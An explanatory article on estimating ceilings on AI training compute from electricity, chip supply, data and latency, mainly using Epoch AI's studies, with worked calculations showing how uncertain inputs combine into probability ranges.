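# Resource ceilings on AI compute: estimating them as ranges instead of single limits

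## What a resource ceiling is and why forecasts use one

A resource ceiling is the largest amount of computation that a physical input, such as electricity, would allow AI developers to carry out by a given date. Forecasters use ceilings to test whether the rapid growth of AI computing can continue. Training a larger model takes more chips, more power to run them and more data, and the industries that supply these inputs have grown more slowly than AI training has. The fullest published set of ceilings comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that in August 2024 estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Epoch AI considered what would be technically feasible and left open whether companies would pay for it.

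### Training compute and its growth

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, as the model processes text, images and other data. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication, and write the totals in powers of ten. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP to train, which is 2 followed by 25 zeros. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude.

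FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI processor in mid-2024, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 1e26 FLOP in that time. They performed 4e25, or 40% of the maximum, because chips in a large cluster are idle for much of the time until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

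Companies use many kinds of chips, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. For example, Epoch AI estimated that 600,000 assorted chips at Microsoft were equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. The conversion is based on manufacturers' published peak speeds, and performance in use may differ.

Epoch AI found that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. For frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, it found growth of 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Few technologies have spread nearly as fast. Mobile phone adoption at its fastest doubled each year, and genome sequencing grew 3.3 times a year. Small differences in the growth rate compound. Over six years, growth of 4 times a year multiplies compute by about 4,000, and growth of 5 times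 a year multiplies it by about 15,600.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that forecasters should start from such a trend and assume it will continue unless they find an obvious reason it cannot. A shortage of inputs would be such a reason, and the growth rates give some cause to look for one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), frontier training compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles only every 9 months. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre doubles every 7 months. Training runs have therefore been taking a growing share of the world's chips.

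A single training run can take a growing share of the world's AI chips for some time, because the share started small. *AI in 2030* estimated that one frontier run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity while under way, and projected that installed capacity would grow 2.3 times a year. If the compute used in training runs kept growing 4 to 5 times a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after roughly five to seven years. Longer runs have also helped, since doubling a run's length doubles its compute without extra chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more hardware.

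### Electricity, chips, data and latency

Discussions of resource ceilings focus mainly on electricity, chip fabrication and training data. An H100 draws up to an estimated 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, so Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 needed about 27 megawatts. Chip fabrication depends on a few firms, above all TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's processors. Training data is mainly text, which developers count in tokens (words or fragments of words). The largest known training datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion.

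The institute also examined latency, the minimum time that sequential computation takes. A model passes data through its layers one after another, and training must finish one batch of data before it starts the next. More chips let a developer process bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch improves the model very little. A run therefore takes at least the number of batches multiplied by the minimum time for each. In one of the institute's examples, the largest possible run is about 6e31 FLOP if each layer needs at least 120 microseconds per batch, a batch holds 60 million tokens and the run lasts up to nine months. That example leaves out delays between servers, which lowered the figure to 7e30 in another calculation. The institute's final estimate was 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, based partly on a speculative assumption that batches can grow as models do. Even the low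 end is about 6,000 times the largest training run known today, so latency has played a small part in the debate.

### Whose compute, and in what units

Figures for AI compute may describe one training run, one company or the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. A single training run gets only part of a company's compute. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

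Turning a ceiling on the world's compute into a ceiling on one training run requires an assumption about the share that run can use. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that the best-equipped developer could devote 26% of the world's AI chips to its largest run, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. *AI in 2030* gives a share of 2.5%, but for actual runs rather than the largest run a developer could attempt. The two figures are therefore compatible, though confusing them would shift the ceiling by a factor of about ten. Shares also limit how long leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world total. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together hold 20% of world compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%.

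The 20 million chips are a stock, the number in existence at one time, while the number sold in a year is a flow. A training run uses chips from the stock, but a chipmaker's expansion plan describes the flow, so an estimator has to add up several years of production to estimate the stock. If annual chip sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise for years. Similarly, the existing web is a stock of text, and each year's new writing is a flow.

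People often confuse electrical capacity with energy. Capacity is the power a plant can deliver or a data centre can draw, measured in gigawatts (GW). Energy is the quantity used over time, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh). Drawing 1 GW for a full year uses 8.76 TWh. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 310 GWh. Over 100 days, that would be an average draw of about 130 megawatts; over 50 days, it would need twice the power. At the national level, the United States has about 1,200 GW of installed generating capacity, but it produced 477 GW on average in 2023.

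Capacity in gigawatts doesn't translate directly into computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose a little under tenfold, from 0.2 to 1.9 GW, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold.

A supply ceiling differs from a demand projection. Goldman Sachs projected that US data centres would use 400 TWh in 2030, an average of about 46 GW. That is a forecast of what customers will want, so it is weak evidence of how much the power industry could deliver if someone paid for more. Epoch AI used projections of this sort to estimate available supply, and called the result "arguably conservative" for that reason. The estimate could also be too high if the plants and power lines assumed in a projection are finished late.

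### One number or a range

A point cap is a ceiling stated as a single number. Suppose one forecaster expects the largest training run to grow to 2e29 FLOP and then stop growing, while another puts the limit for 2030 between 2e28 and 2e30 FLOP, the range Epoch AI derived from power supply. Both forecasts are centred on 2e29 FLOP on a logarithmic scale.

The point cap is easy to test against events and to feed into a larger model, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, or whether the number is a best guess, a safe minimum or an outer limit. Epoch AI offered 2e29 as a scale that would likely be feasible by 2030, so a forecast that treats it as an upper limit misrepresents that claim. The range shows that power might halt the trend well short of 2e29 or might allow ten times as much. If compute grows 5 times a year, the hundredfold spread amounts to nearly three years of growth. But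 a bare range does not show whether values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends. Readers may also be tempted to average the two ends, which gives about 1e30, five times the centre.

How much a reader can infer from a range depends on how the estimator built it. The range of 2e28 to 2e30 is a probability interval. Epoch AI assigned a spread of values to each uncertain input, drew from these spreads at random many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reported the middle 80% of the results. By this estimate, there is a 10% chance that the true limit is below 2e28 and a 10% chance that it is above 2e30. The spreads came partly from evidence and partly from the researchers' guesses, so these probabilities are a judgment and could be badly off.

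Other ranges are sets of scenarios. To project how many large models developers will release, Epoch AI placed a "conservative" and an "aggressive" case on either side of a median, varying investment in the largest run, the number of models per year and the number close to the largest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which progress to 2030 slows because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continues at its present rate or accelerates. Without further work, nobody can say how likely outcomes beyond the extreme cases are. The August 2024 study's range of 1 to 5 GW for a single data-centre campus is close to this kind, because its ends correspond to particular projects. The low end is a 960-megawatt contract that Amazon had signed, and the high end is the 5 GW campuses that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning.

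A range can also be a pair of hard bounds, each supported by an argument that the true value cannot lie beyond it. The lower bound on feasible training compute is the size of the largest run anyone has completed. For an upper bound based on chip supply, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC would devote all its capacity for its most advanced processors to AI chips until 2030, and arrived at 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. This bound is itself a range because TSMC's future output is uncertain, and it would no longer hold if TSMC expanded faster than Epoch AI projected.

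### The largest known training runs

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI bases it largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

Public information about the training compute of closed models, whose developers keep the details private, is sparse after early 2025. Where companies disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred training compute from a model's benchmark scores. No published estimate for a closed frontier model of 2026 had been found by October of that year. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its flagship model on more than 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days, but gives no total in FLOP. If the chips were H100s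 running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, 100 days would yield about 3.5e26 FLOP, and chips three times as fast would bring the total to around 1e27. A commenter under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* also guessed about 1e27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud, assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit speed.

Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from Grok 4 would put the record training run of October 2026 at 3e27 to 4e27 FLOP, several times higher than these rough figures. Growth may have slowed, or the figures may be too low, and outsiders cannot tell which without disclosures from developers. Developers sometimes choose not to train the largest model they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5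 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, to continue that pattern. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 without a run of that size.

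## How a resource estimate is converted into a range of compute

Forecasters turn an estimate of a resource, such as the electricity available in 2030, into a ceiling on one training run by multiplying a chain of factors:

compute in FLOP = resource base × accessible share × share going to AI × share one run can claim × duration × hardware efficiency × utilisation

The resource base is the total amount of the input, and the accessible share is the part that data centres could obtain by the target date. The next two factors account for what other industries, other developers and other uses of AI will use. Duration is the length of the run in seconds. Hardware efficiency is the peak number of operations per second for each unit of the resource, which is a watt for electricity and one chip for chips. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve, which was 40% in Meta's Llama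 3.1 run.

Training data needs a different last step because a dataset limits the size of the model worth training on it, not the speed of the computation. Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens per model parameter and six operations per parameter per token. Training compute is therefore 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so a tenfold range in usable data becomes a hundredfold range in compute.

### A worked example for electricity

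Suppose a developer has a 5 GW campus to itself for 300 days in 2030. This figure already accounts for the shares, so only the last three factors remain. At 8-bit precision, which is coarser than 16-bit, an H100 performs about 2e15 FLOP/s. Dividing by 1,700 watts gives 1.2e12 FLOP/s per watt, and a fourfold improvement in chips by 2030 would raise this to 4.7e12. Five billion watts would then support 2.4e22 FLOP/s. Over 300 days, or 2.6e7 seconds, the chips could perform 6.1e29 FLOP at full speed, or 2.1e29 at 35% utilisation, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 2e29 for this case.

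The 35% is inferred from Epoch AI's estimate of 7e28 FLOP for a 100-day run on the same campus. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.0e29 FLOP in that time, so the implied utilisation is about 34%. Elsewhere the same study used 40%, for instance to calculate that 16 million H100s could perform 2e29 FLOP in six months. The mismatch may come from rounding in another factor, such as an efficiency gain of 3.4 instead of 4. Using 40% here would raise the result only to 2.4e29 FLOP.

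A shift towards reinforcement learning could matter more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Generating those attempts takes up much of the chips' time and uses them less fully than ordinary training does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10% utilisation, the 5 GW campus would deliver about 6e28 FLOP in 300 days.

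The fourfold gain in efficiency assumes that the trend from 2010 to 2024, an improvement of 1.28 times a year, continues. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allow a partial check. Nvidia's GB200, from the generation after the H100, has 2.53 times the H100's 8-bit speed and uses 2,090 watts, compared with 1,453 for the H100, excluding cooling, so it does about 1.75 times as much work per watt. At the trend's rate, that gain would take 2.3 years. Nvidia's generations come roughly two years apart, so efficiency improved at close to the assumed rate up to the GB200.

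The assumed duration of 300 days, nearly ten months, is longer than the two to nine months Epoch AI expected in its main estimates. In separate work, Epoch AI argued that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, and expected frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. A two-month run on the same campus would provide only about 4e28 FLOP.

The calculation for a training run spread over many data centres includes the shares again. The table below starts from all US generating capacity and uses Epoch AI's central figures for 2030. The duration of 4.2 months is the midpoint of two and nine months on a logarithmic scale.

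| Factor | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| US generating capacity | 1,200 GW | 1,200 GW |
| Share accessible to data centres | 7.5% | 90 GW |
| Share of that going to AI | one third | 30 GW |
| Share one run can claim | 26% | 7.8 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 4.7e12 FLOP/s per watt | 3.7e22 FLOP/s |
| Duration | 4.2 months | 4.1e29 FLOP |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.6e29 FLOP |

The result is again close to 2e29, although the run is less than half as long as in the campus example and uses more power.

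### Guessed percentiles and repeated sampling

To obtain a range, Epoch AI guessed three values for each uncertain input. The true value should have a 10% chance of lying below the lowest guess, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 90% chance of lying below the highest. The researchers then fitted a metalog distribution to each set of guesses. This is a flexible family of curves that can pass exactly through the percentiles a person supplies, even when they are lopsided. In its simplest three-term form, the value at probability y is

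value(y) = a + b × ln(y/(1−y)) + c × (y−0.5) × ln(y/(1−y))

At y = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so a is the median. The coefficient b sets the width of the curve, and c sets its skew. Three guesses are just enough to determine all three coefficients.

The curve also supplies values that nobody guessed. For the share of AI chips available to one run, the guessed percentiles were 16%, 26% and 40%, and the simple metalog puts the 1st percentile at about 6% and the 99th at about 56%. Those outer values come from the curve's formula, not from any evidence about AI companies. Epoch AI ruled out impossible values by keeping percentages between 0 and 100 and annual growth factors above 1.

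Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each input's distribution and uses those values in the chain of calculations to produce one possible ceiling. Epoch AI also used a Gaussian copula, which makes chosen inputs tend to rise and fall together while each keeps its own distribution. Some of these correlations are between inputs for different resources, and they matter when a forecaster combines the ceilings.

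### How uncertainty accumulates

A rough version of the simulation needs only a pocket calculator. Suppose each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and when the factors are independent the variances of those logarithms add as well. The width of an 80% interval on the logarithmic scale is always 2.56 standard deviations, so the squared widths also add:

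w² = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

Here w is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the top and bottom of a range, so a fourfold range has a w of log₁₀ 4, or 0.60. Three such factors give a combined width of √3 × 0.60 = 1.04, which is an 11-fold range. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would instead give a 64-fold range. That is far wider than an 80% interval, because three independent factors all fall below their 10th percentiles only once in a thousand draws. Under these assumptions, the 64-fold range would contain the true value about 97% of the time.

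Epoch AI's estimate of the compute available to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 shows how well the shortcut works. It combines three quantities, each with a 90% interval. Google owned 5.0 million H100-equivalents (4.25 to 5.85 million, a 1.4-fold range), 69% of them were running (55% to 88%, 1.6-fold), and DeepMind could use 46% of those (32% to 67%, 2.1-fold). Adding the squared widths predicts a 2.5-fold range for the product, while multiplying the extremes would give 4.6-fold. The simulation gave 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million, which is also 2.5-fold.

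Because the widths are squared, the widest factor largely determines the width of the combined range. Combining one factor that has a tenfold range with two that have twofold ranges gives a 12-fold range, and removing all uncertainty about the two narrower factors would only reduce it to tenfold. Growth rates often become the widest factor because their uncertainty compounds. If annual chip production grows by between 30% and 100% a year, output after six years has a 13-fold range.

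The rule applies only to quantities that are multiplied together. Epoch AI calculated the table's 30 GW for AI by subtracting 60 GW of other data-centre demand from a total of 90 GW, so a 10% error in the total alone would change the AI figure by 30%.

Treating factors as independent understates the combined range when they move together. If three fourfold factors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined range grows from 11-fold to about 30-fold, and with perfect correlation it reaches 64-fold. To include this kind of dependence, Denain and Wu used one utilisation figure and one chip rental price for every AI model of the same kind in each of their 50,000 draws. Separate draws for each AI model would have let the errors cancel, making the total look more certain than it was.

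Whether power and duration are correlated makes a large difference to the range of compute Epoch AI derived from power limits. Epoch estimated that a distributed run could draw 2 to 45 GW and last two to nine months, and its final range was 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. If power and duration were independent, combining them would give a range of about 32-fold, compared with the published hundredfold. Pairing 2 GW with a two-month run and 45 GW with a nine-month run, at 40% utilisation, gives almost exactly the published range. Uncertainty about other inputs, such as chip efficiency, accounts for some of the extra width.

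Another part of the range's width may come from an assumption that looks mistaken. The study's appendix lists a correlation of +0.5 between the length of a run and the growth of data-centre power, on the grounds that developers short of power would train for longer. That reasoning implies a negative correlation, because longer runs would go with slower growth in power and partly make up for it. If the correlation applied to the whole power supply, +0.5 would widen the 32-fold range to about 59-fold and −0.5 would narrow it to about 15-fold. The actual effect would be smaller, since growth is only one of the inputs to the supply. Still, if the simulation used the sign printed in the appendix, the range for power is probably somewhat too wide.

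### The share of chips available to one run

Epoch AI estimated that the company with the most AI chips held 33% of the world's stock and could devote 80% of its chips to training when it launched a large run. Multiplying the two gives the 26% in the table. Epoch AI applied this share to electricity as well as chips, because companies with more chips also have more power capacity.

The 33% is Google's estimated share of the world's stock of AI compute at the start of 2024. Epoch AI put Google's stock at 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents and the world's at 1.5 to 3.5 million. The logarithmic midpoints are about 750,000 and 2.3 million, and their ratio is 33%. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a range of roughly 15% to 70% for Google's share. Epoch AI used 20% to 50%. A narrower range is reasonable because Google's chips are part of the world total, so an error in counting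 them affects both numbers. Multiplying 20%, 33% and 50% by a fixed 0.8 gives the final 16%, 26% and 40%, so the final range doesn't include any uncertainty about the 80%.

The 80% figure assumes that a developer uses as much compute to serve a model as it used to train it, and serves it in the year after training. If training compute quadruples every year, the developer uses four units to train the 2030 model for each unit it uses to serve the 2029 model, so training takes 80% of the total. Epoch AI first describes the split as three quarters to one quarter and then arrives at 80%, but using 75% would lower the final share only from 26% to 25%. The assumed growth rate matters more, because training would take 67% of the total if training compute doubled each year and 50% if it stopped growing. A forecaster who still uses 80% after a shortage has begun to slow growth would therefore overestimate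 the compute available to one training run.

Later evidence suggests that developers divide their compute differently. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute almost evenly between research and training on one side and serving on the other, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving, a split of about 60 to 40, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that the final runs for all its released models took 9.6% of it. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

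These percentages measure spending. Final runs would account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Spending is still the more useful measure for the conversion chain, because it roughly follows chip time and the chain counts utilisation separately.

Usage can also peak briefly above its annual average. If OpenAI had put that entire 9.6% into a single three-month run while its number of chips stayed constant, the run would have occupied about 38% of the company's research chips and a smaller share of all its chips. Even 38% is less than half of the 80% that Epoch AI assumed. But Epoch AI was asking what a developer could do, and a company could use a new cluster for one enormous run before turning it over to customers. The spending figures show how much experimental work and revenue the company would have to postpone to do this.

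Another weakness of the 33% figure is that an AI laboratory may not be able to use all the chips its parent company owns. By Epoch AI's later count, Google still owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But around half of Google's capacity served its cloud business's customers and products, and DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents were about 10% of the chips running worldwide. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%.

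Replacing 33% with 10% to 15%, and keeping the 80%, would give one run 8% to 12% of the world's chips. A power ceiling of 2e29 FLOP for distributed training would fall to between 6e28 and 9e28. With compute growing 5 times a year, developers would reach the lower ceiling six to nine months earlier. The estimate for a single 5 GW campus would not change, since it is based on one developer having the whole site.

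### What a percentile means when a researcher supplies it

For most inputs to a resource ceiling, a percentile expresses a researcher's degree of belief. US data-centre power, for example, will have only one growth rate between 2024 and 2030. A researcher who gives 10% a year as the 10th percentile believes there is a 90% chance that growth will be higher. By contrast, if a factory tests ten thousand chips, the 10th percentile of their speed is a fact about those chips.

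Some of the uncertainty may be about what a source meant. OpenAI did not say whether the 1.9 GW it reported for the end of 2025 included cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assigned a 90% probability that the figure excluded them and included both possibilities in its simulation.

Epoch AI acknowledges "some guesswork" in the inputs to its *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In the documentation, it describes its range of 25% to 75% for DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024 as "a fairly unprincipled guess", and calls a similar range for Meta "vibe-sy". The simulation treats these numbers the same way as well-documented ones. Drawing more samples makes the percentiles steadier, but it cannot correct a poor guess.

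If researchers are overconfident about the inputs, the final range will be too narrow, and the spread rule can be used to estimate by how much. Suppose their 80% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, and the errors are lognormal. Every input interval, and the interval for the final result, would then need to be about 1.5 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. A final range stated as hundredfold should have been roughly thousandfold. Detecting this bias requires comparing a long record of intervals with what happened, to see whether about eight in ten contained the true value.

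Asking more people helps only if they bring different information. For *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 13 Epoch AI staff members gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for two inputs, including investment in the largest training run of 2028. The researchers' chosen paths for these inputs were close to the average of the staff forecasts. This agreement shows that the paths reflected opinion inside the institute, but colleagues who read the same evidence can make the same mistake.

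An uncertain input widens the compute range only slightly if the result barely depends on it. Epoch AI was unsure how much of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which perform less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Raising the assumed share from 20% to 80% lowered the estimate of Anthropic's compute by only 15%.

Comparing an estimate with a second one based on different evidence is a stronger test. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's disclosed power capacity and separately from its reported spending on cloud services. For the end of 2025, the two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, they gave 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third, although the 90% intervals overlapped. Estimates for 2030 can't yet be checked this way, because they depend on growth rates that nobody has observed.

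## Electricity: how much power AI could draw

In August 2024, Epoch AI judged that electricity would probably limit the largest training runs before chips, data or latency did. Its conservative estimate of available power counts only supply that is already planned, forecast or expected from current trends, and leaves out any extra power plants that AI companies might pay for. The estimate covers only training runs inside the United States.

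### From 40 GW of data centres to one training run

The calculation begins with the electrical capacity of US data centres in 2024. They drew a little over 20 GW on average, but data centres rarely run at full capacity. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, said its data-centre customers used 60% of their capacity, and experts whom Epoch AI consulted suggested 40% to 50%. Dividing 20 GW by these percentages gives a capacity of 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch AI used 40 GW.

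That starting point may be low. Epoch AI compared it with figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, which counted about 36 GW in North America at the end of 2023 and expected 48 GW a year later. These figures looked consistent with Epoch AI's starting point, but they cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring a site's total power needs to 1.2 to 1.5 times that amount, which would raise 36 GW to between 43 and 54 GW.

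Epoch AI assumed that capacity would grow 10% to 30% a year, with 15% as its central figure. North American capacity had grown about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and construction plans for the next two years implied 32%. Dominion was planning for 10% to 15% a year, another Virginia utility expected 17%, and Goldman Sachs projected 15% for the United States as a whole. At 15% a year, 40 GW grows to just over 90 GW in six years.

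Most of this capacity would serve websites, cloud software and other ordinary computing. AI data centres accounted for about 3 GW at the end of 2023, leaving 37 GW for everything else. Forecasts put growth in these other uses at 8% to 11% a year. At 8% they would need about 60 GW in 2030, so about 30 GW would remain for AI, ten times as much as in 2023. If the largest run received 26% of that, it would have about 8 GW.

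Epoch AI then allowed for uncertainty in the growth rates and in current capacity, and estimated that one run could draw 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. A hand calculation gives a similar range. If total capacity grows 10% a year, 12 GW remains for AI, and a run that uses 16% of it gets 2 GW. If capacity grows 30% a year, 134 GW remains, and a 40% share is 54 GW.

A run of this size would probably have to span several data centres, which must exchange updates after every batch of training data. Epoch AI calculated that updating a model of 16 trillion parameters through a single fast network switch of 2024 would take about 5 seconds per batch, limiting a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. Sites can use many switches in parallel, and switches are getting faster, so Epoch AI expected connections in 2030 to support 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, roughly ten times what the power supply would allow. Epoch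 AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* later analysed a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, but predicted that developers would build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

### What a single campus could obtain

Epoch AI estimated that a training run on one campus could draw 1 to 5 GW, enough for 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. One way to supply a campus is to build it beside a power plant. At least 27 US plants have more than 2.5 GW of capacity, and the largest, the Grand Coulee dam in Washington State, has 6.8 GW. However, other customers have probably signed long-term contracts for much of this output. Two utilities opposed Amazon's plan to take 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its fair share of grid costs. A new plant above 3 GW takes about five years to build.

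A campus can instead draw on many plants through the local grid. The nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest US hub, had a combined capacity of 5 GW in 2024, and regional plans implied about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI therefore thought it unlikely that training in one locality could use more than 10 GW. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult.

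The campus estimate depends on whether a few very large projects succeed. It is narrower than the estimate for distributed training because the amount of power other data centres use doesn't affect it.

### Why the subtraction is fragile

The 30 GW for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, both uncertain, so modest changes in their annual growth change it a lot. Before rounding, Epoch AI's central figures are 93 GW in total, 59 GW for other uses and 34 GW for AI. If other uses grow 11% a year instead of 8%, they reach 69 GW and leave 23 GW for AI. If total capacity also grows 12% a year instead of 15%, it reaches only 79 GW and leaves just under 10 GW for AI. Together, these three-percentage-point changes cut AI's supply by about 70% and the largest run from about 9 GW to 2.5 GW.

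The table gives the power left for AI in 2030 under other combinations.

| Annual growth of total capacity | Other uses grow 8% a year | Other uses grow 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 GW | 2 GW |
| 15% | 34 GW | 23 GW |
| 20% | 61 GW | 50 GW |
| 30% | 134 GW | 124 GW |

If the total grows by 10% and other uses grow by 11%, AI would have less power in 2030 than it had in 2023. This is hard to believe, since AI companies can outbid most other users. The subtraction assumes that ordinary computing gets all the power it needs and AI gets what is left. Epoch AI acknowledged that cloud companies might give AI a larger share if it proved more profitable.

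AI's power demand can be estimated by counting chips. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of each type of AI chip by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. By this estimate, all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. A projection by Epoch AI and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, assumed that half of the world's AI capacity was in the United States. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put the American share of AI data centres above 70%. Shares of 50% to 70% imply 15 to 21 GW in the United States, or 12 to 17 GW if a fifth of the chips were not yet running.

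On the path that Epoch AI projected in 2024, US AI capacity would have been 6 or 7 GW by then. Adding overheads to that figure would not close the gap. The evidence is mixed, though, because EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which reported the joint projection, put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, in line with the 2024 path. In a guide for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote that AI used a few percent of US electricity. Three percent would be about 14 GW on average, which supports the higher count. Patel also expected companies to add about 20 GW in America during 2026. On balance, the estimate of 30 GW for 2030 now looks too low.

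### The 4 to 16 GW projection

In its summary of its joint project with EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, a range that is widely quoted. It projects how much power developers will want if present trends continue, whereas the range of 2 to 45 GW is an estimate of supply. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

The method divides the growth of training compute by the growth of hardware efficiency and run length, both of which reduce the power needed. EPRI reports that compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. It assumes that hardware efficiency will improve 33% to 52% a year and that runs will lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. With example values of 40% and 15%, power demand would grow 4.2 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.6 times a year. The forecast used growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The largest training runs in 2025 drew 100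 to 150 MW.

Epoch AI said it had not modelled supply limits in detail and that the upper end of the range might not be feasible, so the 16 GW figure is not a ceiling.

The central case in 2024 left little spare power. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI expected better chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two, and longer runs by three. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW, compared with a projected supply of 8 GW. But if runs lengthen by only 10% a year, as in the low case of the EPRI paper, the same run would need more than 9 GW, and the projected supply would fall slightly short.

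Forecasts for the whole industry have risen since. Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. EPRI and Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW plausible for 2030, and Ostrovsky wrote that demand could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) covers all data centres worldwide, including those not used for AI. In its central projection, their consumption rises from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, which is an average draw of 108 GW. Its scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 TWh, and it does not assign them probabilities.

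Conservative supply estimates draw on demand forecasts, so they can change when those forecasts are revised. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, a law firm's survey of the US power industry, reports that forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. The same estimation method would have given a far higher ceiling in 2025 than in 2022, although most of the grid was the same.

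### What makes electricity accessible

Accessible electricity is power that a data centre can use by the target date. A country may have enough generating capacity while a particular site has no power to spare. The site needs a plant to generate the power, lines to carry it, transformers to change its voltage, and permits for all three. Epoch AI gave the following typical times in 2024.

| Requirement | Time needed |
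|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| New transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Approval to connect a new plant to the grid | 5 years on average |
| Power station above 3 GW | About 5 years |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |

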